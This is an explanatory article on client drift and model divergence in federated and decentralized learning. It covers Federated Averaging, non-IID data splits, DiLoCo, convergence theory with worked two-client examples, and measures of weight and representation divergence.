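# Client drift and model divergence in federated and decentralized learning

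## Training copies apart and averaging them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate machines, such as phones or hospital computers. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for a while on its own data. A server then averages the copies into one, and the machines resume training from the average. Decentralized learning works the same way but without a server, so neighbouring machines average their copies with each other. Since 2023 researchers have also trained large language models this way, across data centres that exchange weights only occasionally. A copy that trains separately for a time is a replica. Writers on federated learning call it a "client", and writers on decentralized learning often call it an "agent".

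Replicas trained on different data move toward different solutions, which Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) call client drift in *SCAFFOLD*. Their average may then be a worse model than joint training would give. The same problem raises the question of whether the parts of a very large future AI, each continuing to learn from separate experience, would keep the same values or come to pursue conflicting goals.

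### Why training leaves the single machine

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A small network for reading handwritten digits may have 1.7 million of them, a large language model many billions. The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, lower being better. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Training subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, again and again:

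$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla F(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $F$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Inside one data centre, many chips can train copies of a model without the copies diverging. Each chip computes a gradient on its part of the batch, the chips average their gradients, and all of them take the same step. This requires communication at every step, which is sometimes impractical.

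Federated learning began with phones. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term for models that learn from what people type and photograph. Such data include passwords and private messages, which is a good reason not to collect them. Phones also upload slowly (the paper assumes 1 MB/s or less) and take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, so communication limits training far more than computation does. Leaving the data on the phone only partly protects privacy, because updates can leak information. In a simple word-count model, for example, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

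Hospitals and banks face legal limits as well. Sen, Aparna and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning*, cite the European data-protection regulation GDPR and the American health-privacy law HIPAA. The largest AI developers face physical limits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, clusters of more than 100,000 accelerator chips can outgrow the power, cooling and floor space of one site, and even optical links between regions add delay.

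### Federated Averaging

Suppose $K$ clients hold the data, client $k$ has $n_k$ examples, and all of them together have $n$. Write $F_k(w)$ for the average loss of weights $w$ on client $k$'s examples. The joint objective, the quantity training is meant to make small, is a weighted sum of the client losses:

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

With these proportions, $f$ is the average loss over the pooled data, so a client with 900 examples counts nine times as much as a client with 100. Karimireddy and colleagues instead give every client equal weight, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, doubt that treating all examples alike still makes sense when clients differ.

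McMahan and colleagues minimize $f$ with an algorithm they call Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and broadcasts the current weights $w_t$ to them.
2. Each chosen client makes several passes over its own data in small batches, taking one gradient step per batch. With 600 examples, batches of ten and five passes, that comes to 300 steps.
3. The clients send their new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ back, and the server averages them in proportion to the number of examples each client holds.
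4. The average becomes $w_{t+1}$, the starting point for the next broadcast.

The steps a client takes alone are local steps, and one stretch of local steps with the averaging that follows it is a round.

If every client takes part and takes exactly one step, using all its data, nothing is lost by working apart. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of $F_k$ at $w_t$. Then

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta g_k) = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t)$$

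and averaging the weights gives the same result as one ordinary step on the pooled data. The equality fails at the second local step. By then each client has moved, so each computes its gradient at a different point, and the sum is in general no longer the gradient of $f$ anywhere. All the later trouble starts here.

Taking more local steps between averages lets the clients' models drift apart, but it can greatly reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues counted the rounds that a small image network needed to reach 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, with ten of 100 clients taking part in each round. When they distributed the images at random, the network needed 626 rounds with one step per round and 20 with 300 local steps per round. When they gave each client images of only about two digits, it needed 483 rounds with one step and 229 with 300. Taking five full-batch steps per round on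 the two-digit clients required 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as taking one.

Skewed data did not always make local training less effective, though. In a text experiment where each client held the lines of one Shakespearean role, local steps cut the number of rounds from 3,906 to 41. On a randomly shuffled version of the same text, the cut was smaller, from 2,488 to 192. McMahan and colleagues guess that a few roles had enough text to make long local training worthwhile.

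McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging weights works by training two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then mixing their weights in varying proportions. When the networks started from different random weights, their average was far worse than either network. Starting both from the same random weights gave an average with a clearly lower loss, over the full training set, than the better of the two. Federated Averaging meets this second condition because it gives every client the same starting weights in each round. Both sets of images were random samples of the same data, so the test doesn't show how far a common start helps when replicas train on different kinds of data.

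### How data differ from one replica to another

If examples are assigned to clients at random, then for any given weights, each client's loss equals the joint loss on average. Such data is called IID (independent and identically distributed). Otherwise the data is non-IID, and a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the joint loss.

Avent and colleagues classify differences between clients' data by which part of the distribution changes, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the right answer. Labels can be skewed. For example, photographs of kangaroos are common on Australian phones and rare elsewhere, though a kangaroo looks the same everywhere. Inputs can differ while the right answers stay the same, as when two people write the same word with different slant and stroke width. The right answer can also differ for the same input. Keyboard users in two regions may follow the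 same opening words with different next words, so the same $x$ has different right values of $y$ on different phones. Avent and colleagues call this last case concept shift, while Vicente et al. (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, call it label concept skew.

Whether replicas can be reconciled depends on whether their differences are compatible or conflicting. Differences are compatible when replicas see different inputs but would agree on the right answer to each, so one set of weights could in principle serve them all. For example, a single model can learn two people's handwriting. When the right answers conflict, no single model can serve every client unless it also receives some information about which client it is serving. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, and the same phrase is always followed by one word in the first client's data and by a different word in the second's.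 The joint loss is lowest when the model gives each word a probability of one half, which suits neither client. Training on the pooled data would produce the same compromise, so averaging is not the cause. Avent and colleagues conclude that conflicting answers may make some form of personalization, in which a model is adapted to each client, essential.

Differences in label skew between clients are mostly compatible, except when inputs are ambiguous. A blurred brown shape is more likely to be a kangaroo on a phone in Queensland than on one in Norway, so the best guess differs. Real datasets probably mix all of these effects, and they change over time. Phones tend to join training at night, while charging, so the clients available at any hour come disproportionately from certain longitudes.

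### The Dirichlet split

Researchers can seldom experiment on a million real phones, so they divide a public dataset among simulated clients, usually by label. The early splits were crude. McMahan and colleagues sorted images of digits by label, divided them into 200 blocks and gave each client two. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) went further in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, giving each of ten clients a single class.

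Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, replaced the crude split with an adjustable one. They divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. For each client they drew random class shares, say 70% ships, 25% frogs and a few per cent of the rest, and dealt the images accordingly. The shares came from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter $\alpha$ controls how similar the clients' mixtures are. As $\alpha$ grows without limit every client gets the same even mixture, and as it falls to zero each client gets only one class.

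An $\alpha$ of 0.1 produces a strongly skewed split, but how strongly depends on notation. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by each class's share of the whole dataset, so with ten equal classes 0.1 becomes 0.01 per class. Many later papers, including *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), apply the full $\alpha$ to every class, so the same number describes a much milder split. One measure of the skew is the probability that two random draws from a single client's class shares give the same class. With ten classes and parameter $a$ per class, its expected value is $(a+1)/(10a+1)$, which gives the following values.

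| $\alpha$ | Applied to each class in full | Divided among ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 92% |

An even mixture would give 10%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a typical client therefore has either about two main classes or barely more than one, depending on the convention, so results from papers with different conventions are not directly comparable. The number of classes also matters. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* treats 0.5 as severe skew, and *Decoupling General and Personalized Knowledge in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that clients differ more from each other with fifty classes than with ten at the same $\alpha$.

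The split moves images between clients but never changes a label, which limits every result based on it. A picture of a ship is labeled a ship on every client, so these experiments produce almost only compatible differences. They are good evidence about replicas that have seen different things, but give very little evidence about replicas that have learned opposite answers to the same question. Avent and colleagues already noted in 2019 that most experiments with artificial splits were of the label-skew kind.

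### Who talks to whom, and how often

In the classic federated setting, each client communicates only with one central server. Avent and colleagues report that training on phones typically draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once, so it carries nothing over from earlier rounds. Google has used this kind of training for its Gboard keyboard. When the clients are organizations, there are typically two to a hundred of them, and each can take part in every round and keep its own records between rounds.

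Peer-to-peer learning has no server. The agents form a network in which each has a few neighbours. In each round, every agent trains a little and then averages its weights with those of its neighbours, a procedure called gossip averaging. There is no global model, only the agents' separate models, which gradually converge under suitable conditions. The network is usually sparse to save communication, so information from one end may take many rounds to reach the other.

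Data centres that only rarely synchronize train few replicas, but each replica is an entire cluster of chips. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how each cluster trains its copy on its own portion of the data for $H$ steps and then computes the difference between its starting and final weights, called the outer gradient. The clusters average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer applies the average as if it were a gradient. If that optimizer merely subtracts the average from the starting weights, the result is plain weight averaging, as in Federated Averaging. DiLoCo's inventors got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of earlier changes into the next one.

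Synchronizing every $H$ steps divides the total traffic by about $H$, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites reductions of up to 500-fold. An operator who owns all the data can also shuffle them before distributing them, so skew between replicas is avoidable here, unlike on phones. The settings are becoming less distinct, however. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the full synchronization with partial mixing among replicas, as in peer-to-peer learning. Decoupled DiLoCo deliberately drops the requirement that all the chips work from one synchronized set of weights. It keeps a central synchronizer but lets it proceed once a minimum number of clusters have reported, and clusters that have fallen behind catch up later. Google DeepMind (2026) used this method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits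 per second.

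## Client drift and when it does harm

During local steps, each replica moves toward the point that minimizes its own client's loss. The average of the replicas therefore moves toward the average of these points, which usually differs from the point that minimizes the joint loss. This movement is called client drift, and Karimireddy and colleagues attribute it to the gap between the two points. Zhao and colleagues had earlier measured large accuracy losses when each client held data from only one class, and Karimireddy and colleagues credit them with first observing drift in experiments.

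### A two-client example

Let the model have a single weight $x$. Client 1 has the loss $\tfrac12 x^2$, which is lowest at 0. Client 2 has the loss $\tfrac32 (x-4)^2$, which is lowest at 4 and curves three times as sharply. If both clients count equally, the joint loss is

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\left[\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac32 (x-4)^2\right] = 3 + (x-3)^2$$

and the joint optimum is 3. It lies closer to client 2's optimum because moving away from 4 costs more than moving away from 0.

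Suppose both replicas start a round at the joint optimum, 3, and use a step size of 0.1. Their gradients are 3 and −3, so the first step takes them to 2.7 and 3.3, and their average is still 3. At the new positions the gradients are 2.7 and −2.1. They no longer cancel because client 2's loss is more sharply curved, so its gradient has shrunk faster. The second step takes the replicas to 2.43 and 3.51, which moves their average away from the optimum to 2.97.

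A short calculation gives the point where the average settles. For a quadratic loss with curvature $a_k$ and optimum $c_k$, each gradient step multiplies the distance to $c_k$ by $1-\eta a_k$. After $H$ local steps, client $k$ has covered a fraction

$$s_k = 1-(1-\eta a_k)^H$$

of the distance from its starting point to its own optimum. A round that starts at $x$ therefore ends at the average

$$x + \tfrac12\left[s_1(c_1-x) + s_2(c_2-x)\right]$$

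and the average stops changing when the bracket is zero, at

$$\bar{x} = \frac{s_1c_1+s_2c_2}{s_1+s_2}$$

The joint optimum has the same form with the curvatures as weights, $(a_1c_1+a_2c_2)/(a_1+a_2)$. With one local step, $s_k$ is just $\eta a_k$, so the two points coincide. With many steps every replica gets all the way to its own optimum, each $s_k$ approaches 1, and the average settles at the plain mean of the client optima. In the example $s_1 = 1-0.9^H$ and $s_2 = 1-0.7^H$, which gives these values:

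| Local steps per round | Average settles at | Joint loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 3.37 |
| 50 | 2.01 | 3.99 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 4.00 |

More rounds don't help, because ten-step training stays at 2.39. Smaller steps reduce the bias. With ten local steps of size 0.01, the average settles at 2.93, but each round removes only 18% of the remaining distance to that point, compared with 81% at a step size of 0.1. A single local step of size 0.1 removes 20% per round and has no bias. In this example, making the steps small enough to control the drift eliminates the advantage of taking ten of them.

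If both clients instead have a curvature of 2, with losses $x^2$ and $(x-4)^2$, the fractions $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal for any number of local steps, so the average settles at 2, which is also the joint optimum. The replicas still separate, and ten steps from 2 take them to 0.21 and 3.79, a distance of 3.57. In the biased example, ten steps from the settling point take them to 0.84 and 3.95, a distance of only 3.12. The replicas end up further apart in the harmless case, so the distance between them is a poor guide to how much damage averaging does.

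When a model has more than one parameter, the joint optimum may not lie between the client optima. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) constructs two bowl-shaped losses with optima at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ whose joint optimum is $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. If each client trained to completion before averaging, no weighted average of their models would reach that point.

### The worst case

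To prove how fast Federated Averaging converges, theorists have to limit how much the clients can differ. The usual limit is bounded gradient dissimilarity. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues use, there must be constants $G \ge 0$ and $B \ge 1$ such that, for all weights $w$ and $K$ equally weighted clients,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\nabla F_k(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f(w)\|^2$$

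At the joint optimum, the joint gradient $\nabla f$ is zero, so the last term disappears. $G^2$ must therefore be at least as large as the mean squared client gradient at that point, where the client gradients still point in different directions.

Under this assumption they prove a lower bound. For any positive $G$ and $\mu$ there are client losses, all with curvature at least $\mu$ everywhere, on which Federated Averaging with two or more local steps still has an error after $R$ rounds of at least

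$$f(w_R) - f(w^*) \ge \text{constant}\times\frac{G^2}{\mu R^2}$$

where $w^*$ is the joint optimum. The bound holds even when every client takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all of its data. Random batches and absent clients therefore can't be the explanation, and the slowdown comes from drift.

The two-client example suggests where the $R^2$ comes from. For small steps, the bias is roughly proportional to the step size, and the excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of the step size. But the step size can't be much smaller than $1/R$, or the averaged model would not reach the optimum in $R$ rounds. That leaves an excess loss of about $1/R^2$. On losses like these, ordinary gradient descent on the joint loss cuts the excess loss by a constant factor every round, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a fixed number of extra rounds. For the same reduction, Federated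 Averaging on a worst-case problem needs ten times as many rounds in total.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how common they are. $G$ is also an unreliable sign of them, because it can be larger for a harmless problem. The mean squared client gradient at the joint optimum is 9 in the example with unequal curvatures and 16 in the harmless example with equal curvatures.

### Drift that cancels

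In practice, Federated Averaging often converges well on data from very different clients. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das et al., 2022) points out that SCAFFOLD, an algorithm built to correct drift, should in theory need far fewer rounds than Federated Averaging but performs about the same on many realistic federated datasets. The paper attributes this mismatch to the dissimilarity assumption, because proofs that rely on it bound the error of the average update by the average size of the clients' separate errors, which ignores their directions. For example, if two clients have errors of 5 and −5, the bound is 5 even though the errors average to zero.

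Their alternative measure, average drift at optimum, keeps the directions. Start every client at the joint optimum $w^*$, let each take $H$ full-gradient steps to reach $w_k^{(H)}$, and average the results. The measure is the distance that the average has moved, divided by $\eta H$ to put it on the scale of a gradient:

$$\rho = \left\|\sum_k p_k\,\frac{w^*-w_k^{(H)}}{\eta H}\right\|$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's share in the average. In the example with unequal curvatures, ten steps take the replicas from 3 to 1.05 and 3.97, which gives $\rho = 0.49$. With equal curvatures, $\rho$ is zero for any number of steps. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with curvature above some positive minimum) and full gradients, Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance to the optimum shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, down to a floor proportional to $\rho^2$. If $\rho$ is zero,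 differences between clients add nothing to this bound, and extra local steps can speed up training.

They demonstrate the point on a linear model. Each label is a weighted sum of the input's entries plus random noise. The true weights and the kind of noise are the same on every client, but the inputs may differ from client to client. Each client has only a few examples and partly fits their noise, so its own optimum misses the true weights. The client gradients at the true weights consist entirely of noise terms, so noisier data can make the gradient dissimilarity arbitrarily large. However, the noise is independent of the inputs, so the clients' errors point in unrelated directions and average out. With $n$ examples on each of $M$ clients, a typical client gradient at the true weights has a size of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of $M$, while $\rho$ is of order $1/\sqrt{nM}$. As $M$ grows,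 $\rho$ goes to zero and Federated Averaging converges exponentially fast for any suitably small step size.

In this result, the errors that cancel come from small, noisy samples, and all clients share the same rule connecting inputs to answers. It therefore does not show that dissimilarity is harmless in general.

Measurements on realistic data support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used ordinary mini-batch SGD to train models on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and on next-word prediction for Stack Overflow posts grouped by user. They then had the clients take local steps from these approximate optima. As the number of steps grew, the squared average drift stayed close to zero, while the average of the clients' separate squared errors slowly rose. They also took measurements at several points in a run of Federated Averaging on FEMNIST. After 50 and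 100 rounds, the bound that ignores direction was about ten times larger than the quantity it bounds. Both grew slowly with more local steps and then levelled off, whereas the older theory allows for quadratic growth.

Two datasets are a small sample, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models because a neural network's loss isn't strongly convex. The data were also divided by person, and differences between people's handwriting are mostly compatible. The same paper acknowledges that larger differences do go with slower convergence on artificially skewed splits.

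Some of the clients' drift cancels in the average on any data, because their first gradients always average to the joint gradient. *CovFedAvg* (Lucchetti and Völp, 2026) compares the replicas in a single round with a centralized model that takes the same number of steps on the joint loss. For small steps, its bound on a replica's distance from the centralized model grows in proportion to the step size, while its bound on the average's distance grows with the square of the step size. After two steps from 3 in the example, the replicas are 0.57 and 0.51 away from the centralized model, which stays at 3. Their average is 0.03 away, within the bound of 0.06. The average's advantage over the individual replicas shrinks as the clients take more local steps.

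### When the right answers conflict

The two-client example is a case of conflict. We can read $x$ as the slope of a line through the origin that predicts answers from inputs. Client 1's data fit a slope of 0 and client 2's fit a slope of 4, so the same input has different right answers on the two clients. Client 2's loss curves more sharply because its inputs are larger. Adding a thousand more clients of each kind would leave the average at 2.39, because every client with small inputs pulls it toward 0 and every client with large inputs pulls it toward 4. More clients help in the linear model with shared labelling because their errors there are random. If both clients' data fit a slope of 3, the average would settle at 3 for any number of local steps, however different their inputs.

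When conflicting answers go together with differences in curvature, the clients' pulls therefore don't cancel. Otherwise, the pulls can cancel completely even when the clients contradict each other. In the example with equal curvatures, averaging finds the joint optimum of 2, where each client has a loss of 4, although either could reach zero loss alone. So a small average drift is good evidence that averaging does about as well as joint training, but no evidence that the clients agree or that one model suits them all. Wang and colleagues advise users to consider personalized models when the drift is very large, but this example suggests that they may be worth considering when it is small, too.

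### Newer assumptions

Training can also be slow when clients agree on the optimum. Patel considers two clients whose losses are both lowest at the same $w^*$. One client's loss depends only on the first of two weights, and the other's only on the second. Each client corrects only its own weight, so averaging at best halves the remaining error in each round, even with unlimited local steps. Both clients' gradients are zero at $w^*$, and training is slow because their losses curve in different directions. Doubling the averaged update would solve this problem in one round, but Patel constructs another on which no such rescaling makes local steps worthwhile.

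Theorists have therefore recently turned to curvature. The strictest form of bounded dissimilarity, with $B=1$, bounds the difference between client gradients and the joint gradient at every point. Patel proves that quadratic losses can satisfy this bound only if they all have the same Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature in every direction. The example with unequal curvatures violates this bound because the difference between the two gradients, $12-2x$, grows without limit as $x$ moves away from 6.

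Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, instead bound the size of the client gradients at the joint optimum and the differences in curvature between clients at every point. They compare Federated Averaging with mini-batch SGD, in which each client computes the same number of gradients per round but computes them all at one shared point. For convex losses, Federated Averaging does better when clients take many local steps, the gradient noise is low and both bounds are small. The bounds must shrink as $1/\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the number of rounds, so the clients must be more alike the longer training runs.

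Their proof does not assume that the differences between client gradients are bounded everywhere. How far the replicas spread depends on how much the client gradients differ along the path of the average. This depends on how far the average is from the optimum, which in turn depends on how far the replicas spread. If the steps are small enough, these relations keep all three quantities bounded. A lower bound in the same paper matches the result in most regimes, so the guarantee cannot be improved much under the same assumptions.

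An example in the same paper shows that a bias can remain under equal curvature when the losses aren't quadratic. It starts with a loss whose curvature is 1 to the left of zero and 2 to the right. One client's loss adds $x$ to this function and the other's subtracts $x$, so the two losses have the same curvature at every point and their joint optimum is 0. The client optima are −1 and ½, however, so replicas trained to completion average to −¼. The bias arises because the replicas end up in regions with different curvature. Patel and colleagues attribute it to the abrupt change at zero and write that it would disappear for a twice-differentiable loss. That seems too strong, because smoothing the change over a tiny interval would barely move either client's optimum.

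Gradient noise causes a related bias. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts of the error that remains after Federated Averaging with a constant step size settles, one from differences between clients and one from the randomness of the gradients. The second part remains even when all clients have the same data, but it vanishes when the objectives are quadratic. If the loss rises more steeply on one side of its minimum than on the other, a replica moving at random tends to spend more time on the gentler side, so its average position is away from the minimum.

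Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition*, drop the cap on gradient differences. They measure heterogeneity as the lowest joint loss minus the average of the clients' own lowest losses, which is the increase in loss from sharing one model. This measure is 3 in the example with unequal curvatures and 4 in the one with equal curvatures, so it is positive even when conflicting pulls cancel. They prove that, with suitably shrinking steps, the gradient of the joint loss goes to zero even if only some clients take part in each round. They also construct two smooth losses for which no finite $G$ and $B$ exist, although the new measure is at most ½.

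A numerical test used 40 clients with losses in a single weight and widened the range of the client optima from 20 to 200. The old dissimilarity constants hardly changed, with a sum between 0.96 and 1.00, while the new measure rose from 4.8 to 52.7. The error left after 50,000 rounds with all clients taking part rose about elevenfold. The test shows that the old constants can hardly change even when clients differ much more, but it used toy losses chosen to separate the two measures, so it doesn't show how often this happens on real data. Papers still use the older assumption, including *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (2026), which studies training with clients that are often offline.

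### Starting from a pretrained model

Federated experiments usually start from random weights, though in many applications the server has related data on which it could first train a model. *Where to Begin?* (2022), a study from Meta AI, compared the two starting points on four standard benchmarks. Pretraining reduced the training time needed to reach a given error rate and produced models up to 40% more accurate. Less predictably, it also reduced the effect of differences between the clients' data. *CyclicFL* (2023) cites a second study in which pretrained models narrowed the gap between federated and centralized training.

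One explanation, given in *Initialization Is Critical* (2026) for electricity demand forecasting, is that a randomly initialized model tends to lie in a region of the loss landscape where training on different clients' data moves it in very different directions. Pretraining on public demand data gives the clients a shared representation of the main patterns before they train separately.

The quadratic examples can't explain a lasting benefit from pretraining. In them, the average settles at the same point wherever training starts, so a better start would save the two clients some rounds but still leave them at 2.39. A neural network's loss has many valleys, however, and pretraining may place the replicas in one where the client optima are close together or the curvatures are similar. It may also leave less to learn, so that the replicas move less between averages. Either effect would reduce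 drift, and higher accuracy alone doesn't show which one is responsible. Pretraining doesn't remove conflicts between the clients' right answers, because it changes the replicas' starting weights but not the losses they minimize.

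## Distance between weights and difference in behaviour

In the two-client example, the replicas ended a round further apart when averaging was harmless than when it was biased. The distance between two models' weights is a different quantity from the difference between their outputs on the same inputs. Zhao and colleagues made the best-known attempt to connect weight distance to lost accuracy.

### Weight divergence and skewed labels

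The experiments used small convolutional networks, which slide pattern detectors over their input, on three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and recordings of ten spoken keywords. Each of ten clients received a tenth of the training data, drawn either at random, from only two classes, or from only one. For comparison, the same network was also trained centrally with SGD.

When data was split randomly among clients, Federated Averaging came within about 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of central training. With two classes per client, it lost about 2 points on digit recognition, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 12 to 15 on keyword recognition. With one class per client, it lost up to 11, 51 and 55 points, respectively. Starting from a trained network only partly prevented the loss. With one class per client, a CIFAR-10 network pretrained centrally ended at 62% accuracy, compared with 44%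 from random weights and 82% for central training alone.

To explain these losses, Zhao and colleagues started federated and central training from the same weights and compared the results:

$$\text{weight divergence} = \frac{\|w^{\text{FedAvg}} - w^{\text{SGD}}\|}{\|w^{\text{SGD}}\|}$$

This distance is between the averaged model and a centrally trained one, not between the replicas. It grew in every layer as the data became more skewed.

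They also proved an upper bound. A client's step differs from the central step because the client is at a different point and because it sees the classes in different proportions. Let $D_m$ be the distance between the averaged and central models after $m$ rounds of $H$ steps, $p_k(i)$ the share of class $i$ on client $k$, and $p(i)$ its share overall. Slightly simplified, the bound is

$$D_m \le \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[a_k^H D_{m-1} + \eta\, g\, E_k \sum_{j=1}^{H-1} a_k^{\,j}\right], \qquad E_k=\sum_i |p_k(i)-p(i)|$$

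Here $g$ is the largest gradient of any single class's loss along the central model's path. The factor $a_k$ is 1 plus the learning rate times a bound on how fast the gradients change. The term with $D_{m-1}$ is the divergence left from earlier rounds, amplified by further training. The term with $E_k$ is new divergence from skewed labels, and it disappears when $H=1$.

Zhao and colleagues call $E_k$ the earth mover's distance. Half of $E_k$ is the share of its examples that a client would have to exchange to match the overall class mixture. With ten equal classes, $E_k$ ranges from 0 to 1.8.

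The bound is informative for only a few rounds. In the CIFAR-10 runs, a client took 50 steps per round at an initial learning rate of 0.1. If the limit on gradient change were 1, $a_k$ would be 1.1, and the bound would allow existing divergence to grow 117-fold each round.

### Why accuracy falls slowly and then steeply

Zhao and colleagues next constructed five splits for each of eight values of the earth mover's distance and trained for 500 rounds. The accuracies in the table below are theirs, while the middle columns are calculated for a client with one favoured class and equal shares of the other nine.

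| Earth mover's distance | Share of favoured class | Ratio to each other class | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 81.0% |
| 0.36 | 28% | 3.5 | 80.9% |
| 0.72 | 46% | 8 | 80.2% |
| 1.08 | 64% | 16 | 78.2% |
| 1.44 | 82% | 41 | 73.8% |
| 1.62 | 91% | 91 | 69.1% |
| 1.764 | 98.2% | 491 | 54.4% |
| 1.8 | 100% | no limit | 44.0% |

The drop is 7 points over the first 80% of the distance and 30 points over the last 20%. The bound can't account for this steepening because its new divergence is proportional to $E_k$.

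The class ratios may explain the curve. If each class looks the same on every client, the best classifier for a skewed client is the balanced classifier with its odds multiplied by the ratio of class shares. At a distance of 0.72, a replica that fits its data perfectly would favour its main class by a factor of 8, which clear evidence in the image can still outweigh. At 1.764 the factor is 491. At 1.8 the client has no counterexamples, so always giving the same answer minimizes its loss. Accuracy also depends only on the top-scoring class, so moderate shifts in the odds leave most answers unchanged. This explanation is plausible but not a derivation, because averaging ten clients with different main classes cancels some of the bias.

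It also fits the large effect of a few examples from other classes. At an earth mover's distance of 1.764, a client with 5,000 images has only 90 from outside its main class, yet accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than when clients have no such images. Zhao and colleagues used this sensitivity in their remedy, giving clients a small set of shared data.

### What the correlation leaves open

Zhao and colleagues conclude that weight divergence explains the loss of accuracy. But they measured divergence after one round and accuracy after 500, and they varied both only by changing the skew of the data. Skew could therefore increase divergence and reduce accuracy without the divergence causing the loss. The comparison between datasets also counts against a simple link, because CIFAR-10 showed by far the largest weight divergence but the keyword network lost slightly more accuracy, 40 points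 against 37.

The earth mover's distance predicted accuracy well in these experiments, and accuracy varied little among splits with the same distance. However, every client in a split was equally skewed, which may not be true of real clients. The distance also depends only on class shares. If two clients have identical shares but one labels every ship a frog and every frog a ship, the distance between their label mixtures is zero, even though no single model can fit both clients' labels.

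### Which layers diverge

Many later studies compare activations, the numbers that a layer outputs, instead of weights. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both models receive the same inputs, and the activations of a chosen layer form two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input. The products $K=XX^T$ and $L=YY^T$ then have one entry for each pair of inputs, which records how similarly the layer responds to them. As *FedCKA* (2026) defines it,

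$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

where HSIC measures how closely the entries of two matrices vary together. A value of 1 means that the two layers group the inputs in the same way.

In *No Fear of Heterogeneity* (2021), Luo, Chen and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Skewed data made the replicas less similar in every layer, and they were least similar in the classifier, the final layer that turns features into class scores. *PLayer-FL* (2025) found the same contrast between early and late layers after a single pass over the data, and *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) found it in two other kinds of network. *Compare Where It Matters* (2021) found dissimilar late layers even with randomly distributed data, so skew isn't the whole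 cause. However, *GC-Fed* (2025) reports that local and global models are more similar with random data than with skewed data.

Ranking the layers by weight distance gives a different order. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, as the data became more skewed, divergence rose most in the last layer and the first convolutional layer. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but an early layer's weights can apparently move a long way while its responses to images stay much the same.

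Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, added a measure of direction. If $m_k$ is client $k$'s change in weights over a round, drift diversity is

$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\|m_k\|^2}{\left\|\sum_k m_k\right\|^2}$$

The diversity $\xi$ is 0.1 for ten identical changes, 1 for ten equally large changes at right angles, and infinite for changes that cancel out. On skewed data, diversity was highest in the classifier, while early layers behaved much as they did on nearly even data. High diversity does not necessarily mean harm, because the changes sum to zero and $\xi$ is infinite whenever the average has stopped moving, even at the joint optimum.

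Two experiments changed the replicas' divergence directly. In one, Li and colleagues applied SCAFFOLD's drift correction to only the last layers of a small network trained on CIFAR-100. This made the replicas' classifiers more similar and their earlier layers less similar. The network reached 44% accuracy in 15 rounds, compared with 25 rounds when the correction covered every layer and 56 rounds without correction. Greater divergence in the early layers therefore accompanied faster learning.

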